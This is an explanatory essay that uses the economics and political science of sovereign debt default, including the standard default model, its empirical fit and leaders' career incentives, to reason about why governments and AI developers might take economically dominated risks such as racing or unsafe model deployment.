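# Why Actors Take Economically Dominated Risks, and What That Means for AI Race Forecasts

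## What sovereign default and dominated choices are, and why AI forecasters care

Sovereign default is a government's failure to pay its debt on the agreed terms. Forecasters often predict that a government or company will not do something because it would lose more than it gained. Sovereign default fits badly with this reasoning, which is partly why economists and political scientists have studied it for decades. Governments have defaulted on debts they could have paid, and others have kept paying when default would probably have cost their countries less. Forecasters now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), where the action might be releasing a model too early or hurrying to beat a rival.

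Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model in which rational players rush out a technology that might ruin everyone, themselves included, contrary to what Tan calls a widely held intuition. Two players race to deploy an AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. Waiting therefore gives a player no protection from the rival's disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between moving and waiting, and both deploy even when deployment is a losing bet on average. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the winner takes all and that the harm falls evenly, but it is enough to show that rationality alone doesn't guarantee that actors will avoid a risk whose expected harm exceeds its benefit.

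Another version starts from an argument about what states ought to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task, would defeat its own purpose by inviting war, raising the odds of losing control of the system, and concentrating power dangerously at home. Even if all of this is right, it does not follow that states won't race. The paper does not claim that they won't, since in its analysis states race if they believe that others will. It also notes that in 2024 a commission reporting to the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first.

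### Debt that courts can rarely collect

A national government borrows mainly by selling bonds and taking loans. Its lenders include banks, investment funds, other governments and bodies such as the World Bank. If a company refuses to repay its lenders, a court can make it hand over assets, reorganize or close. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) gives two reasons why legal enforcement works poorly against a state. First, few of a state's assets are abroad, and it cannot credibly promise to surrender those at home. Second, legal doctrines protect some of the assets that a foreign court could otherwise reach.

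The main doctrine, sovereign immunity, once meant that nobody could sue a state in a foreign court without its consent. But a 1976 US law let private parties sue foreign governments over commercial activity, Britain followed in 1978, and US courts now treat the sale of government bonds as commercial. Creditors can therefore often win a judgment, but collecting is harder because central bank reserves, usually the most valuable target, typically stay immune.

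Courts can make it expensive for a government to refuse to pay its creditors, but they can seldom collect the debt directly. Elliott Associates, an investment fund, bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, refused the settlement that other creditors took, and won a $57 million judgment in 2000. It then persuaded a Brussels court to block Peru's interest payments to the creditors who had settled. Peru faced default on that entire class of bonds and paid Elliott a reported $56.3 million. After Argentina's 2001 default, creditors had filed almost 140 lawsuits by late 2004, and one of them won a judgment of $725 million, but Panizza and colleagues found that every attempt to seize assets had failed. Argentina returned to international capital markets only in 2016, when it paid the creditors who had held out and had beaten it in US courts.

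A government also writes the law that governs much of its debt. In *Enough Potential Repudiation*, Gelpern and Panizza (2022) argue that researchers should focus less on immunity and more on this authority. In the 1930s, the US government used this power to cancel the clauses in its bonds that promised payment in gold.

Because enforcement is so weak, research on default distinguishes a government's ability to pay its debt from its willingness to pay. The discussion paper *Why do governments default, and why don't they default more often?* treats default by sufficiently rich countries as a matter of "won't pay" rather than "can't pay". In practice the two are hard to separate, because most governments could raise one more tax or cut one more pension. A finance minister who says "we cannot pay" is therefore usually also judging how much hardship the country should bear.

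### Kinds of default

Statistical work tends to treat default as a yes-or-no event. In *Rethinking sovereign default*, a review essay on three historical books, Gill argues that this hides too much. Gill uses a typology from one of the books, Jerome Roos's *Why Not Default?* (2019), which classifies defaults by whether the government cooperates with its creditors and whether it wants to postpone payment or shrink the debt.

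| | To postpone payment | To shrink the debt |
|---|---|---|
| With the creditors | Rescheduling: a slower timetable for the same debt | Restructuring: a partial cancellation (Greece, 2012) |
| Without them | Moratorium: a suspension of payments (Mexico, 1982; Argentina, 2001) | Repudiation: outright refusal to pay (Soviet Russia, 1918) |

Gill adds two types that fit none of these categories. A debtor may pay slightly less than it owes, expecting creditors to decide that the shortfall isn't worth a dispute. Germany did this with its reparations to France in the 1920s; the historian Sally Marks described the yearly gap as "never enough to cause a stir". A debtor may also miss payments unintentionally, which no theory of strategic choice explains. In April and May 1979 the US Treasury paid some holders of its securities late, after Congress was slow to raise the debt ceiling and operational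 problems and a surge of small investors slowed the Treasury's work.

Some cases are hard to classify even with six types. *Sovereign Default*, by Ams, Baqir and colleagues, reports that scholars disagree about whether the 1979 episode was a default. It also notes that Greece missed no payment and broke no contract in its March 2012 debt exchange, though its creditors took deep losses. The paper therefore distinguishes a technical default (a breach that the market disregards) from a contractual one (a breach that outsiders such as rating agencies also call default) and a substantive one (heavy losses for creditors with no breach). These distinctions matter to forecasters because the answer to "Will Greece default in 2012?" depends on the definition, as would the answer to a loosely worded question about whether an AI company will break a promise.

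### What makes a choice dominated

A choice is *economically dominated* if an available alternative is better for the country or company, not counting the decision-maker's own political or career stakes. It is *strictly dominated* if an available alternative is better whatever happens, not only on average. In the following invented example, a government faces a slump, and recovery and continued slump are equally likely. The figures are gains and losses to the nation.

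| Government's choice | Good state: exports recover | Bad state: the slump goes on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructure now | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Keep paying and hope | +6 | −10 | −2 |
| Repudiate | +2 | −4 | −1 |

Repudiation is strictly dominated because restructuring beats it in both columns, so no belief about exports can justify it. Continuing to pay in the hope that exports recover is economically dominated, since it averages −2 against +1 for restructuring. It is not strictly dominated, because it gives the best result of all if exports do recover. It also has the lowest average of any option, so a strictly dominated option is not always the worst on average. If the chance of recovery is above 80 percent, continuing to pay becomes the better bet for the nation. An outsider who sees a government keep paying therefore cannot tell at once whether it is acting against the national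 interest or is just more hopeful about exports.

Whether a choice is dominated depends on whose payoffs are counted, and the table counts the nation's. A finance minister who expects to lose office on the day of a restructuring, but to keep it if exports recover, may reverse the order of the first two rows, and a foreign bondholder would have yet another ranking of all three. So "default would be irrational for Argentina" is incomplete as a forecast without identifying who in Argentina decides and what that person stands to lose.

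If releasing an AI system earns its developer a profit but puts everyone else at risk, the release is bad for the world but not economically dominated for the company, and ordinary self-interest is enough to predict it. For a choice to be dominated, the better alternative must also be available to the actor. In Tan's race, both players would do better if both held back, but each can only decide for itself, without knowing that the other will hold back too. Many claims that racing makes no sense compare it with mutual restraint, which no single actor may be able to choose.

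### The AI decisions and who makes them

Forecasters of AI safety need to predict three such decisions. *Unsafe deployment* means putting a model into use before the safeguards that its developer's own policy calls for are in place. At a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues make that choice, subject to whatever check the board provides. *Racing* means accepting more risk in order to reach an AI capability sooner than a rival. Companies race, and governments may too, through funding, export rules or a state project. Dropping a *safety commitment* means abandoning a published promise to do or not do something to limit AI risk. The most prominent examples of such promises are AI companies' written safety policies, and whoever made the promise can usually withdraw it.

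A developer can almost always hold back a finished model. Release forecasts are therefore almost entirely about whether the developer is willing to do so, with less doubt about ability than in debt cases.

For now, companies make most of these decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions facing AI to Tolkien's talking tree Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, and Amodei said he was ready to wait longer if progress by January fell short (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier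 model to address security*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had dropped a planned release (Otago Daily Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*).

A forecaster who considered only the revenue at stake might not have predicted these cases of restraint. Companies like to publicize such cases, but they would not announce a decision to ship with a safeguard half finished. The public record of AI decisions is therefore probably biased toward restraint, as well as short.

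The debt record is far longer. Tomz and Wright (2007), in *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?*, count 250 defaults by 106 countries between the end of the Napoleonic Wars and 2004. They have output figures for 169 of these defaults and for 7,657 country-years in which borrowers were not in default. That is about one new default for every 45 country-years in good standing. Nobody can yet compute a comparable base rate for AI. *Sovereign Haircuts*, a study of creditors' losses, covers 327 restructurings in 205 spells of default since 1815. The two counts differ partly because they use different definitions, but with either one researchers can compare hundreds of decisions made under kings, juntas and elected parliaments.

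### A puzzle in both directions

If courts are so weak, why do governments repay at all? Gill calls this the central puzzle for scholars of international relations. In *Why not default?*, the thesis that preceded the book, Roos (2016) asks why heavily indebted states outside the rich core do not default more often. Roos's answer is partly that lenders can cut off the short-term credit these states depend on from month to month.

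Weak economies do not explain every default. By Tomz and Wright's count, more than a third began when output was above its trend. Chile stopped paying in 1880 with output over 10 percent above trend. The exact share depends on how the trend is estimated, and a government can run short of money even when the economy is growing. Still, it is hard to attribute all of these defaults to an inability to pay.

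Gill compares Iraq with the Soviet Union to show the difference between a default that a country needs and one that costs more than it has to. After the fall of Saddam Hussein, Iraqi politicians and senior US officials urged the new government to repudiate the dictator's debts. It negotiated instead, and got the same reduction that repudiation would have brought, at a much lower cost. The Soviet government had faced a similar choice in 1918 and repudiated the tsar's debts on principle, although foreign creditors were willing to restructure or even to invest again. A virtual US embargo followed and lasted for decades. Gill, following the legal scholar Odette Lienau, reads the Soviet choice as an expression of political identity, in which the new regime wanted to break with the old one and accepted the economic consequences. The objection that talk of principle is convenient cover for not paying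 is weaker here than usual, since a plea of poverty would probably have served the Soviets better.

Not every default is a mistake. The US cancelled gold clauses in the 1930s, which helped its recovery program at little visible cost. Britain and France suffered few immediate consequences when they stopped paying their First World War debts to the United States. Ecuador declared two of its bonds illegitimate in 2008, bought most of them back cheaply the next year, and obtained debt relief of nearly two-thirds. The measured costs of default are also often short-lived. Before explaining why a government made a dominated choice, analysts should therefore check that it had a better option.

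Other governments do the opposite and keep paying for too long. Chile kept paying in 1921 with output more than 20 percent below trend. Mexico serviced its debts through most of the 1980s, while popular opposition stayed muted. Argentina showed what Roos calls "striking over-compliance" before it suspended payments in 2001. The economies of Argentina and, later, Greece had already shrunk badly by the time the two countries defaulted or restructured. Gill suggests that some governments in this position are delaying to limit the political damage, or gambling on a recovery. Economists have trouble estimating how much the delay itself cost, because banking, currency and budget crises usually accompany the default and their costs are hard to separate.

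## The standard economic model of default and how well it fits history

Most economic research on sovereign default builds on a model that Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz published in 1981. They assumed that creditors have no legal power over a government, which therefore repays only when it expects default to leave it worse off. In the standard version, as Gelpern and Panizza describe it, the government has no interests of its own and does the best it can for identical households. Any default in the model is therefore the country's best available choice at that moment, so an economically dominated default cannot happen in it. Real defaults that the model fails to explain are a natural place to look for dominated ones.

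### The default condition

Every year, the government learns the country's income and decides whether to pay the debt that has come due. The debt is a fixed sum, which does not shrink when income does. In the version that Tomz and Wright use, the value of repaying (R) and the value of defaulting (D) come down to two formulas:

R(b, y) = max over b′ of { u(y − b + q·b′) + β·E[V(b′, y′)] }

D(y) = u((1 − δ)·y) + β·E[λ·V(0, y′) + (1 − λ)·D(y′)]

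The government defaults when D(y) is greater than R(b, y).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y, y′ | National income this year and next year |
| b | Debt due this year |
| b′ | New debt, which the government takes on now and owes next year |
| q | The price that lenders pay now for each unit of b′ |
| u(...) | Well-being from a year's consumption; each extra unit adds less than the one before |
| β | The weight on next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1 |
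| E | The average over next year's possible incomes |
| V | The value of entering a year with access to credit: the larger of R and D |
| δ | The share of income that the country loses while in default |
| λ | The chance each year that a defaulter regains access to credit |

A country that repays consumes its income, minus the debt due, plus whatever it raises by borrowing again. Next year it faces the same choice. A country that defaults keeps the money it owed but loses a share of its income, and it cannot borrow until lenders readmit it with no debt. Eaton and Gersovitz's original model had no loss of income (δ = 0) and shut defaulters out forever (λ = 0).

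Lenders know all this and set their price accordingly. If p is the chance of default next year and r is the interest rate on a safe investment, then lenders pay q = (1 − p)/(1 + r) for each dollar the government promises to repay next year. With a 10 percent chance of default and a safe rate of 4 percent, the government gets about 87 cents per dollar promised, an interest rate of almost 16 percent. More borrowing makes default more likely and pushes the price down. The country reaches its debt limit when promising to repay more no longer raises any extra money.

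The model links default to bad times because a payment hurts more when income is low. Suppose a country owes 10, cannot get new loans this year, and would lose 2 percent of its income by defaulting. In a good year, with an income of 110, it can consume 100 if it repays and 107.8 if it defaults. In a bad year, with an income of 90, it can consume 80 if it repays and 88.2 if it defaults. Default raises consumption by about 8 percent in the good year and about 10 percent in the bad one. If the later loss of credit is just bad enough to cancel a 9 percent gain, the government will repay in the good year and default in the bad one, which makes default a costly form of insurance against a slump.

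Arellano (2008), in *Default Risk and Income Fluctuations in Emerging Economies*, turned this reasoning into a numerical model that reproduced several features of Argentina's economy, including interest rates that jump in recessions and consumption that swings more than output. Much of the later work used this model as a template.

### Whether the loss of credit is enough

In Eaton and Gersovitz's original model, governments repay only to keep their access to loans. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, objected that the threat of losing this access cannot support lending to small countries if they can still save abroad after defaulting.

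For example, suppose a country owes 100, the most it will ever owe, at 5 percent interest. If it stays on good terms with its lenders, it pays them 25 in a good year (5 of interest and 20 of principal). In a bad year it borrows the 20 back but owes 4 of interest, so it receives 16 on balance. If it instead defaults in the good year and puts 20 in a foreign bank, it is 5 better off at once. In the bad year it withdraws the 20 with 1 of interest, so it has 21 instead of 16 and is 5 better off again. Its savings protect it against bad years as well as the lenders would have, and it never pays interest on the 100.

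Lenders who foresee this will not let the debt reach 100. But the same reasoning applies to a maximum of 50, or of 10, so they will not lend at all. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending must depend on direct sanctions, such as legal action or interference with trade. In the 1988 working paper, they also stated that a reputation for repayment adds nothing to a small country's ability to borrow, even where sanctions make some lending possible.

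The argument holds only if the country can save somewhere safe that creditors cannot reach, at roughly the interest rate it pays on its loans. It also fits some of the history poorly. Borensztein and Panizza (2008), in *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, found few cases in which creditor countries imposed quotas or embargoes on a defaulter. They also cite research on US states in the 19th century. Foreign creditors could not impose a trade embargo on a single state, yet many states repaid, and those that did could later borrow more than those that did not.

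Reputation nevertheless adds little to the amount a country can borrow in the numerical models. Gelpern and Panizza describe a standard model in which a country that would lose only output by defaulting can carry debt equal to 53 percent of a quarter's output. If it would also lose access to credit, the limit rises to 59 percent, or about 15 percent of a year's output, which is still less than many governments owe. Nearly all of the borrowing in such a model therefore depends on δ, the output a country loses by defaulting.

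### What default costs

Countries that default pay more to borrow, but not for long. Borensztein and Panizza compared up to 31 emerging economies between 1997 and 2004. In the first year after a default, a country's spread (the extra interest it pays over a safe borrower) was about 4 percentage points higher than that of a similar country with no recent default. In the second year, the difference was 2.5 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It was small after that. Similarly, defaults before 1995 had no detectable effect on a country's credit rating around 2000.

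The damage to a country's own banks may be more serious, since they often hold a lot of government debt. In Borensztein and Panizza's data on 149 countries from 1975 to 2000, the probability of a banking crisis was 2.9 percent in any year, but 14 percent in the year of a default or the year after. Banking crises raised the probability of a default by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that defaults cause banking crises more often than the reverse, although the data contain few cases of both, and annual figures make it hard to see which came first.

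Borensztein and Panizza found that growth was 1.2 percentage points lower a year during default, and 2.6 points lower in the first year. They found no clear effect of the initial default in later years. They also tried to separate defaults that economic conditions made likely from surprise defaults, and found that growth was about 1 point lower even with the surprise defaults. Defaults also tend to hurt finance ministers and governing parties.

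None of these figures proves that default causes the loss, because recessions also cause defaults. Suppose a drought cuts a country's output by 5 percent and the government then stops paying its debts. A comparison with countries that kept paying would show a loss of 5 percent, even if the default did no harm. Quarterly figures give some reason to suspect this bias, because output usually falls before a default and reaches its lowest point in the quarter when the default happens. The bias can also hide a benefit, if default relieves a country of heavy debt while the recession that led to it is still reducing output.

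Esteves, Kenny and Lennard, in *The Aftermath of Sovereign Debt Crises* (2026), dealt with this problem by using the financial press and creditors' reports to identify the causes of 174 defaults by 50 countries between 1870 and 2010. They attributed 36 percent of the defaults to domestic booms and slumps and set these aside. They kept another 62 percent, which had causes plausibly independent of the domestic business cycle, such as a war, a change of ideology or a collapse in export prices. As a check, they tested whether past growth and inflation could predict each group, and found that they predicted the defaults set aside but not the ones kept.

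In the defaults that Esteves and colleagues kept, output was 1.6 percent lower in the first year and 3.2 percent lower two years later. From the third year on, they could no longer distinguish the loss from zero. This is probably better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of defaulters with other countries. The researchers adjusted for political change, wars and export prices, but no such adjustment can be complete, so a revolution or a fall in the price of coffee may still explain part of the loss. Others have estimated much larger losses, including one estimate for the years since 1970 of 6 percent at first and 10 percent later.

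### Hard and soft defaults

The average cost of default can mislead a forecaster, because governments choose both whether and how to default. *The Output Costs of Hard and Soft Sovereign Default* (Trebesch and Zabel, 2016) uses an index of how harshly governments treat their private foreign creditors. The index starts at 1 for a government renegotiating its debt cooperatively and adds a point for each of nine hostile acts, such as suspending payments without consultation, refusing to negotiate or threatening to repudiate the debt. Peru's score rose from 2 in 1982 to 8 in 1985, when President Alan García took office and imposed a moratorium, and had fallen to 1 by the final settlement in 1997.

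Trebesch and Zabel divided 31 debt crises since 1980 at the middle of the index. In the 15 soft defaults, output dipped slightly in the first year and soon recovered. In the 16 hard defaults, output fell by about 7 percent in the first year and fell further in the second. Five years after the crisis began, it was still more than 5 percent below its earlier level. In their most demanding statistical test, a default like Argentina's in the early 2000s was associated with annual growth 3 percentage points lower than a default like Uruguay's in 2003.

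If the harsh treatment caused these losses, a hard default might often be a dominated choice, since the government could have tried a soft one. Governments negotiate early often enough to make this a real alternative. Martinez, Roch and colleagues (2022), in *Sovereign Debt*, report that 38 percent of restructurings between 1978 and 2010 began before the government had missed any payment. These took 12 months on average, compared with 60 for the others.

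But in Trebesch and Zabel's data, hard defaults, those that scored high on the index, also usually brought much deeper cuts to the government's debt. In *Sovereign Debt Relief and Its Aftermath*, Reinhart and Trebesch (2016) found that debtors' economies improved markedly after creditors wrote off part of the debt, but generally not after creditors only extended the deadlines or lowered the interest. A government that cooperates with its creditors and gets only more time to pay may have avoided a recession without solving its debt problem. Trebesch and Zabel also warn that their results are correlations. An unmeasured shock could have both damaged the economy and made the government more hostile.

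### Defaults in good times

If default is insurance against slumps, it should happen mainly in slumps. Tomz and Wright found only a weak connection. In their record of defaults, 38.5 percent began when output was above trend, and output at the start of a default was on average only 1.6 percent below trend. Across all years and countries, the correlation between being in default and the state of the economy was −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect link and 0 no link.

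They then simulated a version of the model for thousands of years. When they assumed that shocks to growth change a country's income permanently, the simulated country defaulted about twice a century, which is close to the historical rate. But 86 percent of its defaults began when output was below trend, and output was 7.4 percent below trend on average. When they assumed that shocks fade, every default began when output was below trend, but the country defaulted less than once in a thousand years.

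The difference is clearest at the extremes. In the permanent-shock simulation, the chance that a default began was 9.5 percent in the worst twentieth of years, almost 100 times the 0.1 percent chance in the best twentieth. In the historical record, it was 4.3 percent in the worst twentieth, about twice the 2.2 percent in the best.

Argentina paid its creditors in 1917, when output was 24 percent below trend, a deeper slump than those around its defaults of 1890 and 2001. Even in the simulation, more than 90 percent of the worst years brought no new default, because a country that owes little gains little by defaulting. But Argentina was one of the world's largest borrowers in the decades before 1917, so low debt is not an obvious explanation for why it paid.

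Tomz and Wright tried to improve the model's fit by making defaults last ten years on average, as in the historical data, and cutting the direct output loss to a hundredth of its original size. The simulated country's output was then above trend for more of its time in default, as in real countries. But 89 percent of its defaults still began when output was below trend, and lenders would let it borrow only about 0.1 percent of a year's output.

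### Panizza's reply

To decide whether a year was good or bad, Tomz and Wright used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a common method that fits a smooth curve through the whole series of output figures. A long slump pulls the curve down with it, so a terrible year can end up close to the trend or even above it. In a reply that Panizza first circulated in 2022 and published as *Do countries default in bad times? The role of alternative detrending techniques* (2025), Argentina is the leading example. Its economy shrank by 5 percent in 2001, after shrinking the year before. With one common setting of the filter, output that year was still 0.2 percent above trend. (At the setting that Tomz and Wright preferred, it was almost 6 percent below.)

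Panizza instead used a method by the economist James Hamilton, which compares output with a forecast based on the latest figures available two years earlier. A slump that has just begun therefore cannot lower the benchmark. Panizza applied both methods to 79 defaults between 1975 and 2020.

| Defaults and method | Began above trend | Average output compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| Model with permanent shocks (Tomz and Wright) | 14% | 7.4% below |
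| History, 1820–2004, Hodrick–Prescott (Tomz and Wright) | 38.5% | 1.6% below |
| History, 1975–2020, Hodrick–Prescott, two settings (Panizza) | 35% and 44% | 0.9% and 1.2% below |
| History, 1975–2020, Hamilton's method (Panizza) | 19% | 6.9% below |
| History, 1975–2020, constant-growth trend (Panizza) | 54% | 0.2% above |

Panizza got roughly Tomz and Wright's result when using their method, so the newer set of defaults does not explain the difference. A simpler test also supports the reply, because only 20 percent of the defaults began in a year when the country's economy grew faster than its average. But the result depends heavily on the method. If the trend assumes constant growth, most defaults began in good times, as the last row of the table shows.

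The close match with the model is also less exact than it looks. Tomz and Wright calculated the model's 14 percent with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, but Panizza compares it with historical figures calculated with Hamilton's method. A fair test would apply Hamilton's method to the simulated data too, which might raise or lower the model's figure. Panizza examined only the years in which defaults began, so the reply doesn't show how often countries keep paying through deep slumps.

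### How much the model leaves unexplained

The share of defaults in good times exceeds the model's prediction by about 24 percentage points on Tomz and Wright's measure, or roughly 41 of their 169 defaults. The excess is about 5 points on Panizza's preferred measure, or 4 of 79 defaults. The lower figure is probably more accurate for recent decades, since Hamilton's method and the simple growth comparison agree with it. There is no equally good estimate for the 19th century, because Tomz and Wright have output figures for only 11 defaults between 1820 and 1913. Most of those began when output was above trend.

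A country can default in good times without making a dominated choice. The standard model predicts some of these defaults, when a country has borrowed so much that repayment isn't worthwhile even in a decent year. National output can also be a poor guide to what a government can pay. In 2014 Chad's output was above trend by every measure that Panizza reports for individual countries, but the price of oil collapsed late in the year and the state oil company could not repay a large loan from the commodity trader Glencore. Tomz and Wright suggest that defaults may respond more to exports, tax revenue or world interest rates than to total output. This would help explain why defaults come in international waves, as in the 1870s, 1930s and 1980s.

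Ecuador's default in 2008 is harder to attribute to hidden distress. The economy was growing by more than 6 percent, output was almost 4 percent above trend, and President Rafael Correa had promised during his election campaign not to pay. Ecuador was plainly unwilling to pay, but defaulting may well have been a good deal for the country, given how cheaply it later bought back its bonds.

Defaults that fit the model can also involve dominated choices. A government that defaults in a deep recession may have waited two years too long, or provoked creditors who were ready to negotiate, and its default would still count as evidence for the model. So the number of dominated defaults could be higher or lower than the number of defaults in good times.

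Tomz and Wright observe that many defaults that look inexcusable on economic grounds followed political upheavals, which brought to power coalitions that wanted to default for opportunistic or ideological reasons. Esteves and colleagues attribute a third of all defaults since 1870 to politics, though that share includes defaults that no domestic leader chose, such as China's in 1939 under Japanese occupation. The standard model has no elections or coups, and its government has no supporters to reward.

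## Leaders who do not bear the full cost of their decisions

The simplest way to put politics into the standard model is to give the government a leader who wants to stay in office. The leader chooses between a safe option and a risky one, and takes the risky one if

a × G + B × S > 0

G is the nation's average gain from the risky option compared with the safe one, and is negative if the risky option does harm. S is the change in the leader's chance of keeping office. The leader's share of the national result is a, and B is the value of office to the leader, in the same units as G. The first term can include conscience as well as money, since a leader who cares about the country feels some of its losses, while the second term is the leader's private stake.

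### How a strictly dominated choice can pay

Suppose a government can restructure its debt now or borrow at high interest to keep paying. Restructuring is the safe option and costs the country 0. Continuing to pay costs it 2 if exports recover and 20 if they don't, and the two are equally likely, so the average cost is 11. Restructuring is better in both cases, so continuing to pay is strictly dominated.

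The leader bears a tenth of the national result (a = 0.1) and values office at 10. If the government continues to pay, the leader keeps office with probability 0.8 if exports recover and 0.1 if they don't, for an average of 0.45. The decision then depends on the leader's chance of keeping office after a restructuring.

| | Leader unlikely to survive a restructuring | Leader likely to survive one |
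|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping office after restructuring | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chance of keeping office after continuing to pay | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Private stake: B × S | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Share of the national loss: a × G | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Total | +1.4 | −3.6 |
| Decision | Continue to pay | Restructure |

A leader whose chance of surviving a restructuring is below 0.34 will gamble, even though the gamble hurts the country in every case.

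Voters in this example reward the leader for a loss of 2 because they never see that they could have had 0. A restructuring looks like an admission of failure, while a leader who has survived a bad year can claim to have stood firm. If voters could compare the two outcomes, the gamble would probably no longer benefit the leader.

A small a alone does not make a leader gamble. If the leader's chance of keeping office were the same whether they gambled or restructured, the total would be −1.1, and even this fairly selfish leader would restructure. The leader in the table who is unlikely to keep office would also restructure if office were worth less than 4.4, or if a were above about 0.23.

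### Putting off a default

Borensztein and Panizza use a similar rule to explain why politicians try hard to postpone defaults that look unavoidable. A government struggling to pay its debts can default now, at a cost N, or try an emergency program that would prevent default if it worked. If the program fails, the government defaults later at a higher cost, L. Trying the program is good for the country only if its chance of success exceeds (L − N)/L.

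A leader who would lose office with probability θ after a default accepts worse odds. In the notation used above, the leader tries the program if its chance of success is greater than

(L − N) / (L + θ × B/a)

If default costs 10 now and 15 later, the country should try the program only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of working. A leader with the same a and B as before, and a 30 percent chance of losing office after a default, will try it if the chance is above one in nine. Between those two figures, delay is economically dominated because it costs the country more on average than defaulting now, but it is not strictly dominated because it costs nothing if the program works. As a approaches zero, so does the leader's threshold. Borensztein and Panizza write that a politician who cares nothing about the country would delay even with no chance of success. By their formula, such a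 politician would be indifferent at exactly zero, though a few extra months in office would presumably make the politician prefer delay.

They give several reasons why a late default costs more. Budget cuts that nobody believes in can shrink the economy without preventing the default. Uncertainty and high interest rates last longer and discourage investment. Banks may also be pressured to buy more government bonds, which then collapse in value. In Argentina, even Wall Street bankers reportedly had to work hard to persuade the authorities to begin a restructuring.

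A government acting purely in the national interest might also delay default, so delay does not prove that a leader has put staying in office first. Borensztein and Panizza also consider the possibility that governments wait until everyone agrees that default is unavoidable, because lenders punish an excusable default less than an opportunistic one.

### What default costs the people in charge

Applying the rule requires an estimate of S, and the evidence on default is mixed. Borensztein and Panizza list 22 defaults by democracies between 1980 and 2003, with election results for 19 of them, from 12 countries. The ruling coalition lost votes in 18 of the 19 (Ukraine was the exception), and the average change was a loss of 16 percentage points.

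The average somewhat overstates the typical loss. The two largest falls are from Jamaica, where the main opposition party boycotted the 1983 election. Without Jamaica, the average loss is 13 points. The figures also lack a comparison with governments that went through an equally bad recession and kept paying, and voters might have punished those just as hard.

The chief executive changed in 11 of the 22 cases, either in the year of the default or in the next year. Borensztein and Panizza call this more than twice the normal rate of about 20 percent. But the normal rate covers 12 months, and their window covers up to two calendar years. At 20 percent a year, 36 percent of leaders would leave office within two years anyway. Some of the changes also had other causes. Costa Rica did not let its presidents run again, so it would have had a new president in 1982 with or without a default. Argentina's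 president resigned in December 2001, a few days before the government announced the default.

The figures on finance ministers are a fairer comparison, because they use the same time window for defaults and for years without one. Borensztein and Panizza tracked each country's governor at the International Monetary Fund, who is usually the finance minister and sometimes the head of the central bank.

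| | Replaced within a year |
|---|---|
| Quiet years | 19.4% |
| After any default | 25.7% |
| After a default on bank loans | 24.2% |
| After a default on bonds | 40.0% |

The difference for bank loans could be due to chance, but the one for bonds probably isn't, even though the data include few bond defaults. Within 18 months of a bond default, 92 percent of ministers lost their jobs. That figure is harder to trust because turnover in quiet times also jumps, from 19 to 47 percent, when the window grows by only six months.

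In dictatorships, the chance that the minister would leave office within a year rose from 17.5 to 28.7 percent after a default. In democracies it rose only from 21.8 to 24.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Borensztein and Panizza suggest that dictators find it easier to blame and fire their ministers. If so, a minister can have a lot to lose personally when the ruler has little, and a forecast about such a country depends on which of them makes the decision.

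Data on 57 defaults by elected leaders in 36 countries between 1975 and 2005, however, show no clear sign that leaders timed their defaults to protect their careers. If they had, defaults might cluster just after an election, to give voters the most time to forget. Among first-term leaders, 13 percent defaulted in the first quarter of the term, 8 percent in the second, 6 percent in the third and 9 percent in the last. Among leaders in a later term, the rate was 10 or 11 percent in every quarter. Neither pattern is distinguishable from chance.

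In the same data, leaders who defaulted were slightly more likely to win re-election than those who did not. After adjusting for growth, debt and differences between countries, a default in the first quarter of a term was associated with a chance of re-election about 26 percentage points higher. Defaults later in the term had no clear link to re-election, and default had no clear link to how the leader's party fared. The result is fragile, because without the adjustment for differences between countries, the strongest link is with defaults in the last quarter of the term.

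One plausible reason for the link is that voters don't blame new leaders for old debts. Leonel Fernández became president of the Dominican Republic in August 2004, after a bank bailout had doubled the public debt. He restructured the country's bonds the next year and won another term in 2008. In Suriname, Ronald Venetiaan took over in 2000 from a president who had spent borrowed money on civil service pay. Venetiaan restructured the debt and also won re-election. A default may even show voters that a leader is competent enough to recognize when the country should stop paying.

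These findings can be reconciled because they measure different things. Borensztein and Panizza mostly counted votes for the coalition in power, which had often run up the debt itself. The re-election data cover individual leaders and exclude those who could not run again. A forecaster should probably treat S as clearly negative when the government that did the borrowing defaults, and as close to zero or even positive when a newly elected successor does.

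Both sets of figures also have a selection problem. Leaders who expect severe punishment may avoid default, so the recorded defaults come disproportionately from leaders who had less to fear. The threat could therefore be stronger than the observed losses suggest. Borensztein and Panizza did not attempt a formal statistical model of the political costs, and they acknowledge in the published version that they had shown only that a known pattern, in which sharp devaluations hurt governments, seems to extend to defaults.

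### Short horizons

A leader who expects to leave soon has another reason to accept a bad bargain, because many of the costs come later. A leader who ignores everything that happens after leaving office weights next year by β, the weight in the standard model, times the chance of still being in office. If β is 0.95 and the chance of staying in office each year is 70 percent, a cost five years away counts for 13 percent of its size, compared with 77 percent for a leader certain to stay.

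A leader who may soon lose office has reason to default, since the relief is immediate and the loss of credit comes later. The leader also has reason to borrow, because someone else may have to repay. In the numerical model of default in Cuadra and Sapriza (2006), *Sovereign Default, Interest Rates and Political Uncertainty in Emerging Markets*, parties that might soon lose power became short-sighted, and the simulated country defaulted more often and paid higher, more volatile interest rates. Hatchondo and Martinez (2010), in *The Politics of Sovereign Defaults*, describe a large body of empirical work that supports the general idea by finding a link between political stability and default risk.

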